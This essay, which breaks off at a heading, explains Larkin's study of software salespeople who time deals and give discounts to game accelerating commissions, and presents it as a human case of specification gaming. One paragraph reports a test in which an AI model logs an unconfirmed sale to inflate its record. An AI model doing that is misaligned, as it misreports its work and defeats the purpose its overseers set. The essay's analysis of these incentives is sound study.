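# Larkin's study of salespeople gaming their commissions, as a human case of specification gaming

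## How the commission scheme rewards moving a deal

In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (2014), the economist Ian Larkin found that salespeople at a leading business software vendor timed deals to close in the quarters that earned them the most commission, and cut prices to get customers to agree to the timing. The lower prices cost the vendor 6–8% of its revenue.

### How business software sells

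Enterprise software means the big systems that midsize and large companies use for things like accounts, stock and payroll. James Kwak, who worked for two companies in the industry, writes in *The Cost of Comp Plans* that these systems are expensive and can take years to sell. Buyers rarely pay the list price. At the vendor Larkin studied, the average deal was about $350,000 and the average discount was more than 30%. Seven years of records contain only about nineteen deals per salesperson. So a salesperson has few deals, most of them large, and can negotiate both the price and the signing date in each one.

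Salespeople earn a commission, which is a percentage of what they sell, and have a quota, which is a sales target for the quarter or the year. Under the usual plan, as Kwak describes it, the commission is accelerating, meaning that the percentage rises with a salesperson's total sales in the period. It is fairly low until the salesperson reaches quota, then higher, then much higher for sales well beyond it. Firms often set the numbers so that someone who exactly meets quota earns an upper-middle-class income. Someone who sells two or three times the quota can earn more than nearly everyone in the company except the chief executive.

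In *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2007), the economist Luke Froeb gives a typical commission schedule drawn from Larkin's research. A salesperson earns 2% on reaching $100,000 of sales in the quarter, 5% at $500,000, 8% at $1 million, and so on up to 25% at $8 million. In *Incentive Schemes, Sorting and Behavioral Biases of Employees* (2011), Larkin and Leider report the same range for the vendor itself and say that similar plans are common in computer hardware, telecom equipment and aerospace.

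The sales tally resets to zero at the start of each quarter. If a salesperson has sold $950,000 by September 30, a $50,000 deal signed on October 1 counts toward the new quarter and does not raise the rate for the old one. The date of a deal can therefore change the commission rate, and with deals this large, very few are enough to move a salesperson to a higher rate. One average deal in a quarter puts the salesperson at 2%, two at 5%, and three at 8%.

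### Principals, agents and proxies

In economists' terms, the vendor is a principal, who delegates a task, and the salesperson is an agent, who carries it out. The vendor cannot see how hard or how wisely its salespeople work, so it pays them for something it can count. Lazear and Oyer (2007), in *Personnel Economics*, a survey of the economics of pay and hiring, explain the difficulty with a model that George Baker published in 1992. The firm wants a result, V, that it cannot write into a contract, so it pays for a measure, P, that is imperfectly correlated with V. Unlike the firm, the agent knows which actions raise both and which raise only P. If the firm pays more for P, it gets more useful effort but also more of what Lazear and Oyer call "gaming".

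In that model, P is a proxy, the measured quantity that the principal rewards in place of V, which is what it wants. Here V is roughly the vendor's long-run profit, and P is the revenue a salesperson brings in during a quarter. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone makes it a target.

AI researchers call a closely related problem specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of an objective while defeating its purpose. When the objective is a reward, they also call it reward gaming or reward hacking. In one test from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), an AI model keeps a log of confirmed sales. On the last day of the quarter, a customer writes that his team loves the product but that his chief executive still has to approve the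 purchase. If the model logs the sale anyway, it makes its log longer but breaks the rule against recording unconfirmed sales.

Larkin's salespeople were less blatant, since their deals were real. Timing gaming here means moving a deal's closing date to earn more commission, with no gain to the firm. Salespeople usually do this by offering the customer a price concession, an extra discount for signing in the quarter that suits the salesperson.

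### Two deals, apart and together

In this hypothetical example, an airline is ready to sign a $600,000 deal in September, and a bank will sign one for the same amount in November. The quarter ends on September 30, so the deals fall in different quarters. We assume for now that the commission rate the salesperson reaches applies to all of the quarter's sales, from the first dollar.

If the salesperson does nothing, they earn 5% of $600,000 on each deal, or $60,000 in total. If they instead call the bank and offer 15% off for signing by the end of September, the bank pays $510,000. Sales for the quarter are then $1,110,000, which is past the $1 million mark, so the commission is 8% of that, or $88,800. The salesperson is $28,800 better off. The firm loses $90,000 to the discount and pays $28,800 more in commission, so it is down $118,800 on two sales it was going to make anyway.

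It does get the bank's money two months early, but at 6% interest that is worth only about $5,000. More seriously, the example assumes the bank would have signed in November at full price. If the bank was wavering, the discount might have saved the sale, in which case it was worth its cost. The two cases can look identical from the outside, which is partly why timing gaming is hard for a firm to police.

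The salesperson bears very little of the cost of the discount. Moving the bank's deal without a discount would have raised the commission from $60,000 to $96,000. The 15% discount lowers the higher commission by only $7,200, because the salesperson loses 8 cents for each dollar taken off the price. The salesperson therefore gives up $7,200 to gain $36,000, and the firm bears most of the remaining cost of the discount.

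It is less clear whether the vendor's rates applied back to the first dollar of sales. Froeb's list reads as if they did. But Larkin and Leider call these schemes "kinked", which suggests that each rate covers only the sales above its threshold, as with income tax brackets. Kuhn and Yu (2021), in *Kinks as Goals*, define an accelerator as a threshold where the slope of the pay schedule jumps but its level does not, and they cite Larkin's study as one of the few on accelerating schemes. Kwak's description also fits the bracket rule. The bracket rule seems more likely, but the evidence is not conclusive.

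With brackets, the commission is 2% on the first $500,000, 5% on the next $500,000 and 8% above $1 million. The same two deals, closed separately, earn the salesperson $15,000 each, or $30,000 in total. If the salesperson closes them together and gives the bank 15% off, the commission is $43,800. The salesperson gains $13,800 and the firm loses $103,800.

Under brackets, the salesperson gains less from moving the deal but comes out ahead with any discount under half. Under the whole-quarter rule, the discount can't exceed a third, because a larger one would bring the quarter's total below $1 million and forfeit the 8% rate. Few salespeople could offer half price on their own authority. A reader of Kwak's article with 25 years in the industry commented that even discounts of 30% would usually need approval from above.

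### The same deals at a flat rate

Suppose the firm pays a flat 5% on everything. Closed separately, the two deals earn the salesperson $60,000, as they did under the whole-quarter rule. Closed together, with the bank's discount, they earn 5% of $1,110,000, which is $55,500. The salesperson would lose $4,500 and so has no reason to call the bank.

| Commission rule | Commission, deals apart | Commission, deals together with 15% off one | Change for salesperson | Change for firm |
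|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating, rate on whole quarter's sales | $60,000 | $88,800 | +$28,800 | −$118,800 |
| Accelerating, rate only above each threshold | $30,000 | $43,800 | +$13,800 | −$103,800 |
| Flat 5% | $60,000 | $55,500 | −$4,500 | −$85,500 |

Revenue is the proxy in every row. Only the firm's formula for converting revenue into pay changes, and that is enough to make moving a deal lose the salesperson money instead of earning it.

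The incentive to move a deal doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Let r(S) be the average commission rate on quarterly sales of S, so the commission is r(S) × S. Two deals of size a and b earn r(a) × a + r(b) × b if they close in separate quarters, and r(a + b) × (a + b) if they close in the same one. When r rises with S, the rate on the combined total is higher than the rate on either deal alone, so closing them together pays more. The salesperson can then offer a discount to move a deal and still come out ahead, as long as the discount reduces the commission by less than this gain. When r is constant, the two sums are equal, so any discount lowers the salesperson's pay.

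Froeb compares this with manufacturing, where a factory whose unit costs rise with output saves money by spreading production evenly and holding inventory. A salesperson whose commission rate rises with sales instead bunches deals together. If the rate fell as sales grew, the salesperson would want to spread deals across quarters, which would be a different way of gaming their timing.

The problem is therefore only partly that revenue is a poor proxy for profit. Some kinds of gaming do exploit that directly. *How Salespeople Game the System* (Gardner, Wong and Butler, 2025) lists falsified data and fake customers among salespeople's tactics, and either could pay under a flat rate. But a salesperson on a flat rate would lose commission by discounting a real deal to move it from November to September, because total revenue would fall. A flat rate therefore keeps the salesperson's interest aligned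 with the firm's, at least on timing.

The curve is not enough on its own either, because the salesperson also needs some control over when the sale happens. Kuhn and Yu studied 103 menswear shops in China where the sales teams' commission rate rose in steps to twice its starting level, on a tally that reset each month. The scheme resembled the software vendor's, but Kuhn and Yu considered it essentially impossible for the teams to shift sales in time. A man who walks into a shop for a jacket buys it that day or doesn't, whereas a software contract takes months to negotiate, and the parties can bargain over closing it a few weeks earlier or later.

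### Why a salesperson might delay a deal

Instead of hurrying the bank, the salesperson could delay the airline's deal until October, which would also put both deals in one quarter. If the airline was happy to wait, the salesperson wouldn't need to offer a discount. If it wanted 15% off for waiting, the commission would be the same $88,800.

Whether to move a deal earlier or later depends on when the other deals will be signed. Suppose the salesperson also has a retailer due to sign for $500,000 in December, and neither the retailer nor the bank can sign earlier. The fourth quarter will then reach $1.1 million without the airline, while the third quarter has no other deals. Under the whole-quarter rule, the salesperson earns $30,000 on the airline's deal if it is signed in September at full price, but at least 8% of $510,000, or $40,800, if it is signed in October at 15% off. The salesperson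 gains at least $10,800 by selling the same software later and for less. Under brackets the gain is larger, at least $25,800, because the airline's deal on its own in September would earn only $15,000.

Salespeople call this sandbagging, and Gardner and colleagues include it in their list of tactics. It can be worse for the firm than hurrying a deal. The firm gives a discount and pays extra commission in both cases, but with sandbagging it also waits longer for its money, and the customer has a few more weeks to change its mind or talk to a competitor.

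A salesperson on this kind of plan therefore always compares what a deal would be worth now with what it would be worth next quarter, and has reason to hold deals back in a weak quarter and pull them into a strong one. Car salespeople face a similar calculation. *Incentives and gaming in a nonlinear compensation scheme*, which uses transaction data from two North American dealerships, describes a pay plan under which the expected commission depends mainly on where the salesperson stands in the schedule on the day of the sale, so pricing can change from week to week or even day to day.

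The same reader of Kwak's article wrote that software companies have spent thirty years training their customers to seek bigger discounts by buying at the end of the quarter or year.

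## What Larkin measured and how

Larkin worked out what each signing date was worth to the salesperson and checked whether prices were lower when the date was worth more. He needed this comparison because end-of-quarter discounts alone are weak evidence about the effect of commissions. Software buyers expect a better price then and might have held out for it, or the vendor's managers might have wanted a good quarter to report.

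### The records

Larkin had the vendor's own sales records. According to Kwak's summary of the 2014 article, they covered nearly 8,000 deals that 412 salespeople closed over seven years, or about 1,100 deals a year. Kwak also reports an average deal of about $350,000 and an average discount of more than 30%.

Larkin's companion paper, *Paying $30,000 for a Gold Star*, uses the same vendor's records to study an annual award for its top sellers. The sample has 4,412 deals from around 1997 to 2002 and excludes deals under $50,000 and sales outside the US and Canada. The average deal is $660,000, after an average discount of 35.6%. Excluding small deals raises the average, so these figures aren't interchangeable with those in the commission study.

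The vendor used the bracket rule, as Larkin shows in the gold-star paper with a disguised version of the commission table. In that table, the salesperson earns 2% on the first $250,000 of the quarter, 4% on the next $250,000, 8% on the next $500,000, 12% on the next $1 million, and so on up to 24% on anything above $6 million.

### What a deal would have earned in another quarter

Kwak explains that Larkin calculated how much more or less a salesperson would have earned if each deal had closed one quarter earlier or later. He did this for one deal at a time, keeping the salesperson's other deals in their actual quarters.

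Let C(S) be the commission on quarterly sales of S. If a deal of price p closes in a quarter when the salesperson's other sales total A, it adds C(A + p) − C(A) to their pay. In a neighboring quarter with other sales of B, it would have added C(B + p) − C(B). The difference is how much the choice of quarter is worth to the salesperson. In the gold-star paper, Larkin calls this ΔMB, the change in the marginal benefit of the deal.

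A ten-year veteran of the vendor described to Larkin a real deal of about $200,000 that he could close either late in the company's 1999 fiscal year or in the first quarter of 2000. He had no other sales in the fourth quarter of 1999, so closing the deal then would earn him a 2% commission, or $4,000. But he knew a $1.2 million sale was coming in the first quarter. On top of that sale, the same deal would earn him 12%, or $24,000, so he would make $20,000 more by waiting.

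The calculation treats the date of the $1.2 million sale as fixed, and in this case it was, because the customer's IT budget didn't allow an earlier purchase. Sales at this vendor took 12 to 24 months, so salespeople usually knew well in advance when a big one would close. Larkin found that they were good at moving smaller deals to coincide with large ones, which seemed harder to move.

Without a fixed deal, the method would count some gains twice. Suppose a salesperson closes two $500,000 deals in the same quarter. Together they earn $55,000, while in separate quarters they would earn $15,000 each, so bunching them is worth $25,000. Moving either deal out of the quarter would cost the salesperson that $25,000, so adding up the gain for each deal would give $50,000. Treating the larger deal as fixed avoids this, but it relies on that deal being immovable.

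### Whether the gain predicts the date

The gold-star paper tests whether salespeople acted on these gains. Larkin looked at salespeople who had a smaller deal to place and a large deal coming in the next quarter, and used a logit, a type of regression for outcomes with two possible values. The model is:

Pr(deal closes in the quarter before the large one) = f(ΔMB, Ω, ε)

Here ΔMB is the extra commission from waiting for the large deal, Ω is a set of controls (the year, the product, the sales region and how long the salesperson had worked at the company), and ε is the error term. If salespeople were timing deals for commission, a larger ΔMB should make them less likely to close early.

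The vendor also gave the top 10% of its salespeople an annual award, membership in a "Sales Club", which came with a gold star on their business cards, an email from the chief executive to the whole company and a short tropical trip. This gave salespeople near the cutoff a reason to close deals before the year ended, even if waiting would pay more, so Larkin estimated the model separately for them and for two comparison groups.

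| Group | Observations | Average gain from waiting | Effect of an extra $10,000 gain on the chance of closing early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-end, near the award cutoff | 202 | $37,343 | −14 percentage points |
| Year-end, not near the cutoff | 319 | $45,641 | −34 percentage points |
| Salespeople from the top row, at times when the award was not at stake | 484 | $48,118 | −30 percentage points |

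These effects are large. They only hold near the average, since nobody's chance of closing early can fall by more than 100 percentage points, but an extra $10,000 was clearly enough to change the date of many deals. All three estimates are statistically significant at the 1% level.

The award provides a check on the method. The salespeople in the top and bottom rows are the same people, but they responded less than half as strongly to commissions when closing early could win them a gold star. That is hard to explain if customers chose the closing dates. The veteran with the $200,000 deal closed it on the last day of the 1999 fiscal year, giving up his $20,000, because he wasn't sure his sales would otherwise be enough for the club. An award winner who had made a similar choice told Larkin, "I paid $20,000 for that Gold Star."

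### From the gain to the discount

The 2014 article goes on to estimate how much extra discount salespeople gave to get deals to close in the quarter that suited them. A simplified version of this comparison (not Larkin's exact equation) would be:

discount = α + β × gain + γ × X + ε

The gain is the extra commission the salesperson earns by closing the deal in this quarter instead of a neighboring one. X stands for other things that affect the price, such as the product and the size of the deal. β is the extra discount that goes with each extra dollar of gain.

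Suppose two salespeople are each selling a $300,000 system to similar customers on the last day of September. One has already sold $2 million this quarter and the other has sold nothing. Neither expects any other sales next quarter. Under the vendor's commission table, either would earn $7,000 if the deal were signed in October. If it were signed today, the first would earn $45,000 and the second would still earn $7,000. If salespeople who gain more by signing before the quarter ends regularly give bigger discounts on otherwise similar deals, commissions are a likely reason.

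The deals being compared have to be similar in size, though. A big deal produces a big gain, because more dollars earn the higher rate, and big customers also tend to get volume discounts. Without a control for size, β would be positive even if no salesperson had ever moved a deal.

Finally, Larkin used β to estimate the lost revenue. For each deal, he took the discount the model predicts given the salesperson's actual gain, subtracted the discount it predicts with no gain, and multiplied the difference by the list price. He then added up these losses over all the deals and divided by total revenue, which gave an estimated loss of 6–8%.

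### When the deals closed and what it cost

Froeb's *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates*, which describes an earlier version of the study, reports that 75% of sales fell on the last day of the quarter and 5% on the first. A quarter has a little over sixty working days, so an even spread would put less than 2% of sales on each. The first day was therefore also busier than average.

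Kwak notes that discounts were highest at the beginning and end of the quarter. We would expect this if salespeople were pulling some deals forward to just before the deadline and holding others until just after it.

The vendor made about 1,100 deals a year, averaging $350,000 each, for roughly $385 million in annual sales. A loss of 6–8% is therefore about $23–31 million a year, or $21,000–28,000 on the average deal.

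That is still a small part of the total discount. If the average customer paid $350,000 after 30% off, the list price was $500,000 and the discount was $150,000. Gaming the timing of deals would account for less than a fifth of that discount. The rest presumably comes from ordinary bargaining and from list prices that nobody expects to pay.

The vendor gave up about as much in discounts as it paid in commissions, and possibly a bit more. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* puts both the discounts and the commissions at about 7% of revenue. In the gold-star sample, the average commission was $34,600 on a $660,000 deal, which is closer to 5%.

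### Other reasons for quarter-end discounts

Price discrimination means charging customers different prices for the same product, depending on what each is willing to pay. A software vendor might do this deliberately at the end of a quarter, much as a clothes shop holds a January sale. Customers in a hurry would pay more in October, and bargain hunters who would otherwise not buy would wait until December. If the vendor was doing this, the discounts were raising its profit, so it would be a mistake to count them as a loss.

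A deliberate pricing policy would depend on the customer and the calendar, and would not favor a customer because the salesperson had already sold $2 million. Comparing salespeople therefore helps distinguish commission gaming from price discrimination, and Larkin reports that his robustness checks rule out price discrimination as the explanation.

Price discrimination could most plausibly survive this if the vendor gave its best salespeople the biggest customers, who also bargain hardest. Salespeople with high sales would then give larger discounts, whatever the commission scheme. Controlling for the size of the deal and the customer helps address this possibility, as does comparing the same salesperson's good and bad quarters. In the gold-star paper, Larkin found that controlling for customer size never made a significant difference, but that analysis covered which quarter deals closed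 in, not their prices.

Some customers do wait for discounts. In *There must be a better way to sell software*, the software executive Schireson (2011) writes that customers have learned to game the system and don't believe the threat of higher prices next quarter. Their disbelief is often justified. Schireson has frequently seen vendors offer a "this quarter only" price, offer it again the next quarter, and then cut it further when that quarter ends.

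This could even explain the busy first day. A customer who misses the September 30 deadline might sign on October 1 at the price already offered, without the salesperson having planned to delay the deal. So high discounts on the first day don't prove that salespeople gamed the timing.

However, customers can't see a salesperson's sales tally. If customers were the only cause, quarter-end discounts would be about as large for a salesperson who gains nothing from the date as for one who gains $38,000, and missed deadlines would be no more common among salespeople who will earn more next quarter. In the gold-star data, deals were much more likely to close in the later quarter when that quarter paid more.

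I think of the waiting customer as part of the mechanism rather than a rival explanation, because a customer who is happy to wait can get better terms from a salesperson who badly needs the deal today.

Managers are harder to rule out as a cause of quarter-end discounts. The industry insider who commented on Kwak's article thought they were the main cause, because they press salespeople to close every deal they can. He also pointed out that most salespeople are below quota in any given quarter, so they aren't earning the higher rates, and that the targets that matter most are usually annual.

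Those last two points don't fit this vendor very well. Its tally reset every quarter, and in the disguised table the commission rate doubles after the first $250,000, which is less than one average deal. So even a salesperson having a mediocre quarter could gain by timing deals.

Pressure from managers is a more serious objection. For *Real Earnings Management in Sales*, Ahearne, Boichuk and colleagues (2016) surveyed 1,638 sales executives in 40 countries about how likely their companies were to ask the sales side for help when earnings were under pressure. "Real earnings management" means changing actual business activity, such as the timing of sales, to improve reported results.

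Sales managers often have quotas too, so a manager who is just short of one has a personal reason to approve a discount. *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?* (Benson, 2013) used data on 7,492 sales managers at 244 firms. Both managers and salespeople beat their quotas by less than 5% nearly four times as often as they missed them by less than 5%.

According to Larkin, any salesperson at the vendor could give a discount of up to 20% without asking. Discounts in the gold-star sample averaged 35.6%, with a standard deviation of 14.1 points, so more than half of the deals must have exceeded that limit, and managers must have approved many of them.

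Pressure that falls equally on the whole sales force can't explain why some salespeople discount more than others on the same day, but managers may not treat everyone equally. A manager might approve a bigger discount for a top salesperson who is having a great quarter, either out of trust or because that person's deals will get the team over its quota. This would produce the same pattern as timing gaming, and comparing commission gains can't fully separate the two.

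Managers should most want to book sales just before the fiscal year closes. Yet salespeople who had a large deal coming in the new year, and were nowhere near the award cutoff, tended to hold back their smaller deals at year end, and the more they stood to gain by waiting, the more often they did so. This is the opposite of what their managers wanted, unless the managers had already met their targets for the year. Benson's interviews suggest that some salespeople get away with this by misreporting a deal's progress, so that a manager who wants a different closing date won't step in.

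So the commission scheme very likely caused the differences between salespeople. It's much less clear how much it contributed to the quarter-end discounts that all of them gave. Customers might never have learned to wait if salespeople hadn't needed deals so badly at the end of each quarter. In that case the scheme also pushed up everyone's discounts, and the 6–8% figure doesn't include that cost.

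### One vendor and no change of scheme

These findings all come from one company, whose products and sales methods Larkin describes as fairly representative of the industry. The car salespeople in *Incentives and gaming in a nonlinear compensation scheme* also cut prices when they stood to gain more from a sale. But the 6–8% figure depends on this vendor's commission table and on how freely its salespeople could discount, so there is no reason to expect the same figure elsewhere.

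The data are also observational. In the gold-star paper, Larkin acknowledges that unobserved factors may have influenced when deals closed. Causation could also run backwards, with discounts leading to higher commission rates. A salesperson who panics and discounts everything in September will probably close more deals that month, and so reach a higher rate. Comparing salespeople with their own past behavior accounts for those who are always generous, but not for those who are generous for one quarter.

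The vendor could have run an experiment by moving a randomly chosen half of its sales force to a flat commission and comparing the two groups' prices. It did not change its commissions, so the 6–8% is the gap between the prices customers paid and the prices a statistical model predicts they would have paid under a different scheme.

Sales records also contain only the deals that closed. If a salesperson held a deal back until October and the customer went to a competitor, the estimate leaves out the lost sale. Some of the extra discounts probably won customers who would otherwise have walked away, but the estimate counts those discounts as a pure loss. These two errors push the estimate in opposite directions, and it's not obvious which is larger.

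## Whether the scheme still paid for the firm

The discounts cost the vendor 6–8% of its revenue, but Larkin couldn't measure the net effect of the commission scheme because the vendor never tried another one. If accelerating commissions also brought in deals that a flat rate would not have, the vendor could have lost 7% of its revenue to salespeople gaming the timing of deals and still done better overall.

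It would not have needed many such deals. On annual sales of $385 million, a 7% loss is about $27 million, so the same deals would have brought in $412 million without the gaming. Suppose a flat rate would have ended the gaming but also lost the vendor some sales. The vendor would be worse off if it lost more than $27 million of that $412 million, or about one deal in fifteen. (This treats the price of software as nearly all profit, and assumes the vendor pays the same total commission either way.)

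### What the vendor might have gained

The most obvious way the scheme could have benefited the vendor is by getting salespeople to work harder. Under the vendor's disguised commission table, a salesperson who has already sold $6 million in the quarter earns 24% of the next deal, or $120,000 on a $500,000 sale. At a flat 7%, which would cost the vendor about as much overall, the same sale would earn $35,000. But the first $500,000 of the quarter pays only 2–4%, so the scheme gives salespeople more reason to work if they are having a good quarter or expect to, and less otherwise.

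Managers give a different reason, saying only that they need these schemes to keep their "superstar" salespeople, according to Managerial Econ's *REPOST* (2013), a second posting of Froeb's article. Managers at the Chinese menswear company told Kuhn and Yu much the same and added that they wanted to be consistent with other local retailers.

Losing a top salesperson can be very expensive. In Benson's data, 47% of salespeople leave each year, and at the median firm about a quarter of them make three quarters of the sales. The average person in that top quarter therefore sells about nine times as much as the average person in the rest. Some of the gap comes from better territories and luck, which a firm can't easily tell apart from skill.

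The third possible benefit is that the scheme attracts overconfident people, who work hard for commission rates they seldom reach. Larkin and Leider cite a survey at an enterprise software company where the average salesperson expected to earn nearly eight times the average commission. The respondents had nothing to lose by exaggerating, so Larkin and Leider ran an experiment that paid people for accurate predictions.

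In the experiment, 179 people did multiplication problems for nine rounds of two and a half minutes each. They gained a point for each right answer and lost half a point for each wrong one. In the first two rounds, everyone earned a flat 30 cents a point. Larkin and Leider took the better of each person's two scores as a baseline and built an accelerating scheme around it, which paid 20 or 25 cents a point for scores up to one point above the baseline, 35 cents for somewhat higher scores, and 50 cents for scores at least 5.5 points above it. The rate applied to the whole score. With a baseline of 20, a score of 21 earned $5.25 under the accelerating scheme, compared with $6.30 at the flat rate, while a score of 22 earned $7.70, compared with $6.60.

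Everyone tried the accelerating scheme in the third round. In each of the last six rounds, 138 people chose their own scheme and the other 41 were assigned one at random. The most overconfident people were 45 percentage points more likely than the rest to choose the accelerating scheme when the flat rate would have paid more, which cost them about 15% of their pay in those rounds. They were still making the mistake in the last round. In extra sessions with 76 more people, Larkin and Leider showed each person how much a wrong choice had cost, but this made no significant difference.

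The accelerating scheme didn't make people work harder. People randomly assigned to it scored no better than people randomly assigned to the flat rate. But people who chose the flat rate scored about 8% lower than people assigned to it, so a firm that offers only accelerating pay might avoid hiring some less motivated workers.

However, a firm employing the participants would have done better with the flat rate. The accelerating scheme cost 36 to 45 cents a point instead of 30, partly because people improved with practice while their thresholds stayed the same. Real firms, by contrast, usually raise quotas at least once a year. The experiment is good evidence that overconfident people choose accelerating pay, but it doesn't show that firms save money by offering it.

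### A flat rate with the savings shared

Froeb proposes that the vendor switch to a flat rate and split the savings with its salespeople. By his figures, commissions cost 7% of revenue and gaming costs another 7%. If the gaming stopped and salespeople got half the savings, the flat rate would be about 9.8%.

| Sales in the quarter | Commission under the vendor's disguised table | Commission at a flat 9.8% |
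|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $15,000 | $49,000 |
| $1 million | $55,000 | $98,000 |
| $2 million | $175,000 | $196,000 |
| $6 million | at least $655,000 | $588,000 |

If a software vendor dropped accelerating commissions, most of its salespeople would gain. Only those who sell more than about $2–3 million in a quarter would lose, but they are the superstars managers want to keep. One of Froeb's readers replied that salespeople change jobs more readily than almost anyone and will go wherever the pay structure suits them better. Nearly every other software company would still offer accelerating commissions, so a vendor that switched alone could lose its best salespeople to competitors and attract their weaker ones.

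Kwak thinks experienced salespeople, even those who would benefit, would assume the company was trying to cut their pay, and that the resulting suspicion and departures would outweigh the gain in efficiency.

Another reader suggested taking part of each discount out of the salesperson's commission, as many small car dealerships do when a salesperson goes below a set price. This would deal with price concessions more directly. In the earlier example with the airline and the bank, the salesperson gained $13,800 under the bracket rule by giving the bank a $90,000 discount. Charging the salesperson a sixth of that discount, or $15,000, would eliminate the gain. But the salesperson would also hesitate to offer a discount needed to save a sale. The same reader warned that putting too much weight on profit could lose some good sales.

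### Effort or timing

If accelerating pay makes people work harder, their sales should rise, but moving deals also raises sales just before a deadline. Steenburgh (2008), in *Effort or timing*, separates the two by looking at sales after the deadline. If salespeople pulled deals forward from January, January sales should fall short by about as much as December sales rose, but if they only worked harder in December, January sales should be normal.

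Steenburgh studied 2,570 salespeople at a large maker of office equipment from 1999 to 2001. They earned lump-sum bonuses for meeting quarterly and annual quotas, and a higher commission rate on sales beyond the annual quota. On average, a salesperson brought in about $62,000 more than usual in the last month of the year and $6,300 less in the month after. The shortfall was not statistically significant, and even if the estimate is accurate, it accounts for only a tenth of the increase.

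His explanation is that customers buy when their own budgets allow. Independent dealers selling the same products had no reason to bunch sales at the end of a quarter, but their sales rose and fell at the same times as the company's. The company's salespeople may have had to close a deal on the customer's date or lose it.

Steenburgh's result is evidence that bonuses can raise effort, but his method would miss some of what Larkin found. He measured revenue, not prices, so an extra sale won with a steep December discount would count as effort. He also looked for a shortfall only in the month after each deadline, so he would miss a deal pulled forward from March to December, which could easily happen at Larkin's vendor, where sales took one to two years.

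The menswear sales teams that Kuhn and Yu studied could hardly move sales from one date to another, so any response to their commission scheme probably came from effort. The commission rate rose to 1.5 times its starting level when a team met its monthly target, to 1.8 times at 130% of the target and to twice at 160%. Meeting the target also earned a small bonus. Whether a team had a threshold within reach on the last day of the month depended largely on chance, and Kuhn and Yu found that teams sold more on that day when they had one within reach.

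The teams also tended to finish right at a threshold. This is odd because each sale past the threshold pays more, so a team that finds the threshold worth reaching should want to keep going. Kuhn and Yu conclude that teams treated the thresholds as shared goals and got some satisfaction from meeting them. This suggests that accelerating pay can motivate people in ways that a flat rate would not. But a strong last day doesn't prove that the teams sold more over the whole month than they would have at a flat rate.

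### Firms that changed their schemes

Observing one firm under two schemes is more informative. *Non-linear Incentives, Worker Productivity, and Firm Profits* (Freeman, Huang and Li, 2021) studies a Chinese insurer that had been paying new agents monthly bonuses for reaching certain levels of life insurance commission. In January 2015, the insurer raised the thresholds and the bonuses, and extended the scheme from an agent's first nine months to the first twelve.

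Life insurance commissions rose by 38.5% among the newest agents and by 53.7% among those nearing the end of their first year. They barely changed among agents in their 13th to 18th months, whom the scheme didn't cover. Gaming increased too. Agents signed up more customers who later withdrew or whom the insurer rejected as unhealthy, and their monthly totals clustered just above the thresholds. They also sold less of the insurance that the scheme didn't reward. VoxEU's *Non-linear incentives improve worker productivity and earnings* reports that this offset about a tenth of the increase in commissions. Even so, the change was clearly profitable, and the insurer kept about two thirds of the gain.

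The insurer's result is the strongest evidence here that a steep scheme can be worthwhile for a firm despite the gaming. But the insurer's premiums were fixed, so its agents couldn't cut prices to reach a threshold, which was the costly part of the gaming at Larkin's vendor. The agents were also new recruits, so we can learn little from the result about keeping superstars.

Another company gained by dropping its sales quotas. Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair studied the company, a large contact-lens maker, and modeled how each salesperson responded to the pay scheme so they could predict sales under other schemes (Rigoglioso, 2011). They found that dropping the quotas would raise profit, because salespeople who had met their quota had reason to postpone further sales, and those with no chance of meeting it had reason to save their effort for the next period. The company dropped the quotas at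 the start of 2009. Revenue rose by 9%, or about $1 million a month, and the salespeople liked the new plan. Misra and Nair cautioned that the new plan might not suit every company.

Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) persuaded a drug company in an emerging market to replace its quarterly bonuses with commissions. The old plan paid a sales group a lump sum for meeting its quota. The new one paid a fixed rate on all sales above a lower quota, which the researchers set so that a group just meeting the old quota would earn the same as before. Across 458 sales territories, productivity rose by about 24%, with the biggest gains among the weaker groups. Salespeople also moved fewer sales between periods.

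The commission plan reduced timing gaming, but it also led salespeople to neglect other work more. A salesperson at this company visits pharmacies, which place orders, and doctors, whose prescriptions may lead to sales later. The company can't trace a sale to a particular doctor, so it can't pay salespeople for the results of those visits. Under the bonus plan, a salesperson who had met the quota lost nothing by spending time with doctors. Under the commission plan, that time could always have earned more commission at a pharmacy. The loss of goodwill among doctors might not affect sales for some time.

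So one company gained by making its scheme steeper, and two gained by dropping a quota or a lump-sum bonus. These results are compatible because the original schemes had different faults. Companies tend to change a pay scheme when they suspect something is wrong with it, so these gains are probably larger than a typical company could expect.

Changing an incentive scheme can also backfire. *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2020) reports a randomized trial at 294 car dealerships. Some got their sales bonuses in advance and had to pay them back if they missed their targets, which many behavioral economists would expect to raise sales. The estimates are imprecise, but paying in advance seems to have done substantial harm, and the paper shows that it can increase the incentive for gaming.

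### How much salespeople can control

Gaming was common at these firms, but its form and cost depended on the scheme and on what salespeople could control. The insurance agents couldn't change the price of a sale and the menswear teams could hardly change its date, but Larkin's salespeople could influence both. The vendor might therefore have done better to keep its accelerating commissions and lower the 20% discount that salespeople could give without approval.

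That would leave more decisions to sales managers, whose own quotas can also distort those decisions. Benson found that managers close to a quota were more likely to keep poor performers and to lower those salespeople's quotas, because both could bring more sales into the current year, even if they reduced later sales. Benson estimates that managers' own quotas explain 13–15% of the cases in which they kept poor performers or adjusted those salespeople's quotas. A vendor that took pricing away from its salespeople would therefore have to watch its managers more closely.

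## How far the case resembles reward gaming by AI systems

AI researchers often explain reward gaming by comparing it with badly designed incentives for people. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), for example, opens with teachers who teach to the test and scientists who publish many weak papers. Larkin's study, which is about pay rather than AI, would be another good example because it estimates how much money the gaming cost, but it seems to have played no part in the debate about AI risk.

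The nearest AI research is about paying people who work with AI, so it too shows gaming by people rather than by AI systems. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, had 180 people classify distorted images with advice from an AI system. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus a 3 pence bonus if they had worked out the answer themselves. The bonus was meant to stop people relying too heavily on the AI, but it led some to sacrifice accuracy to earn it. A bonus offered only on images where the AI was unsure worked better.

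### Matching the parts

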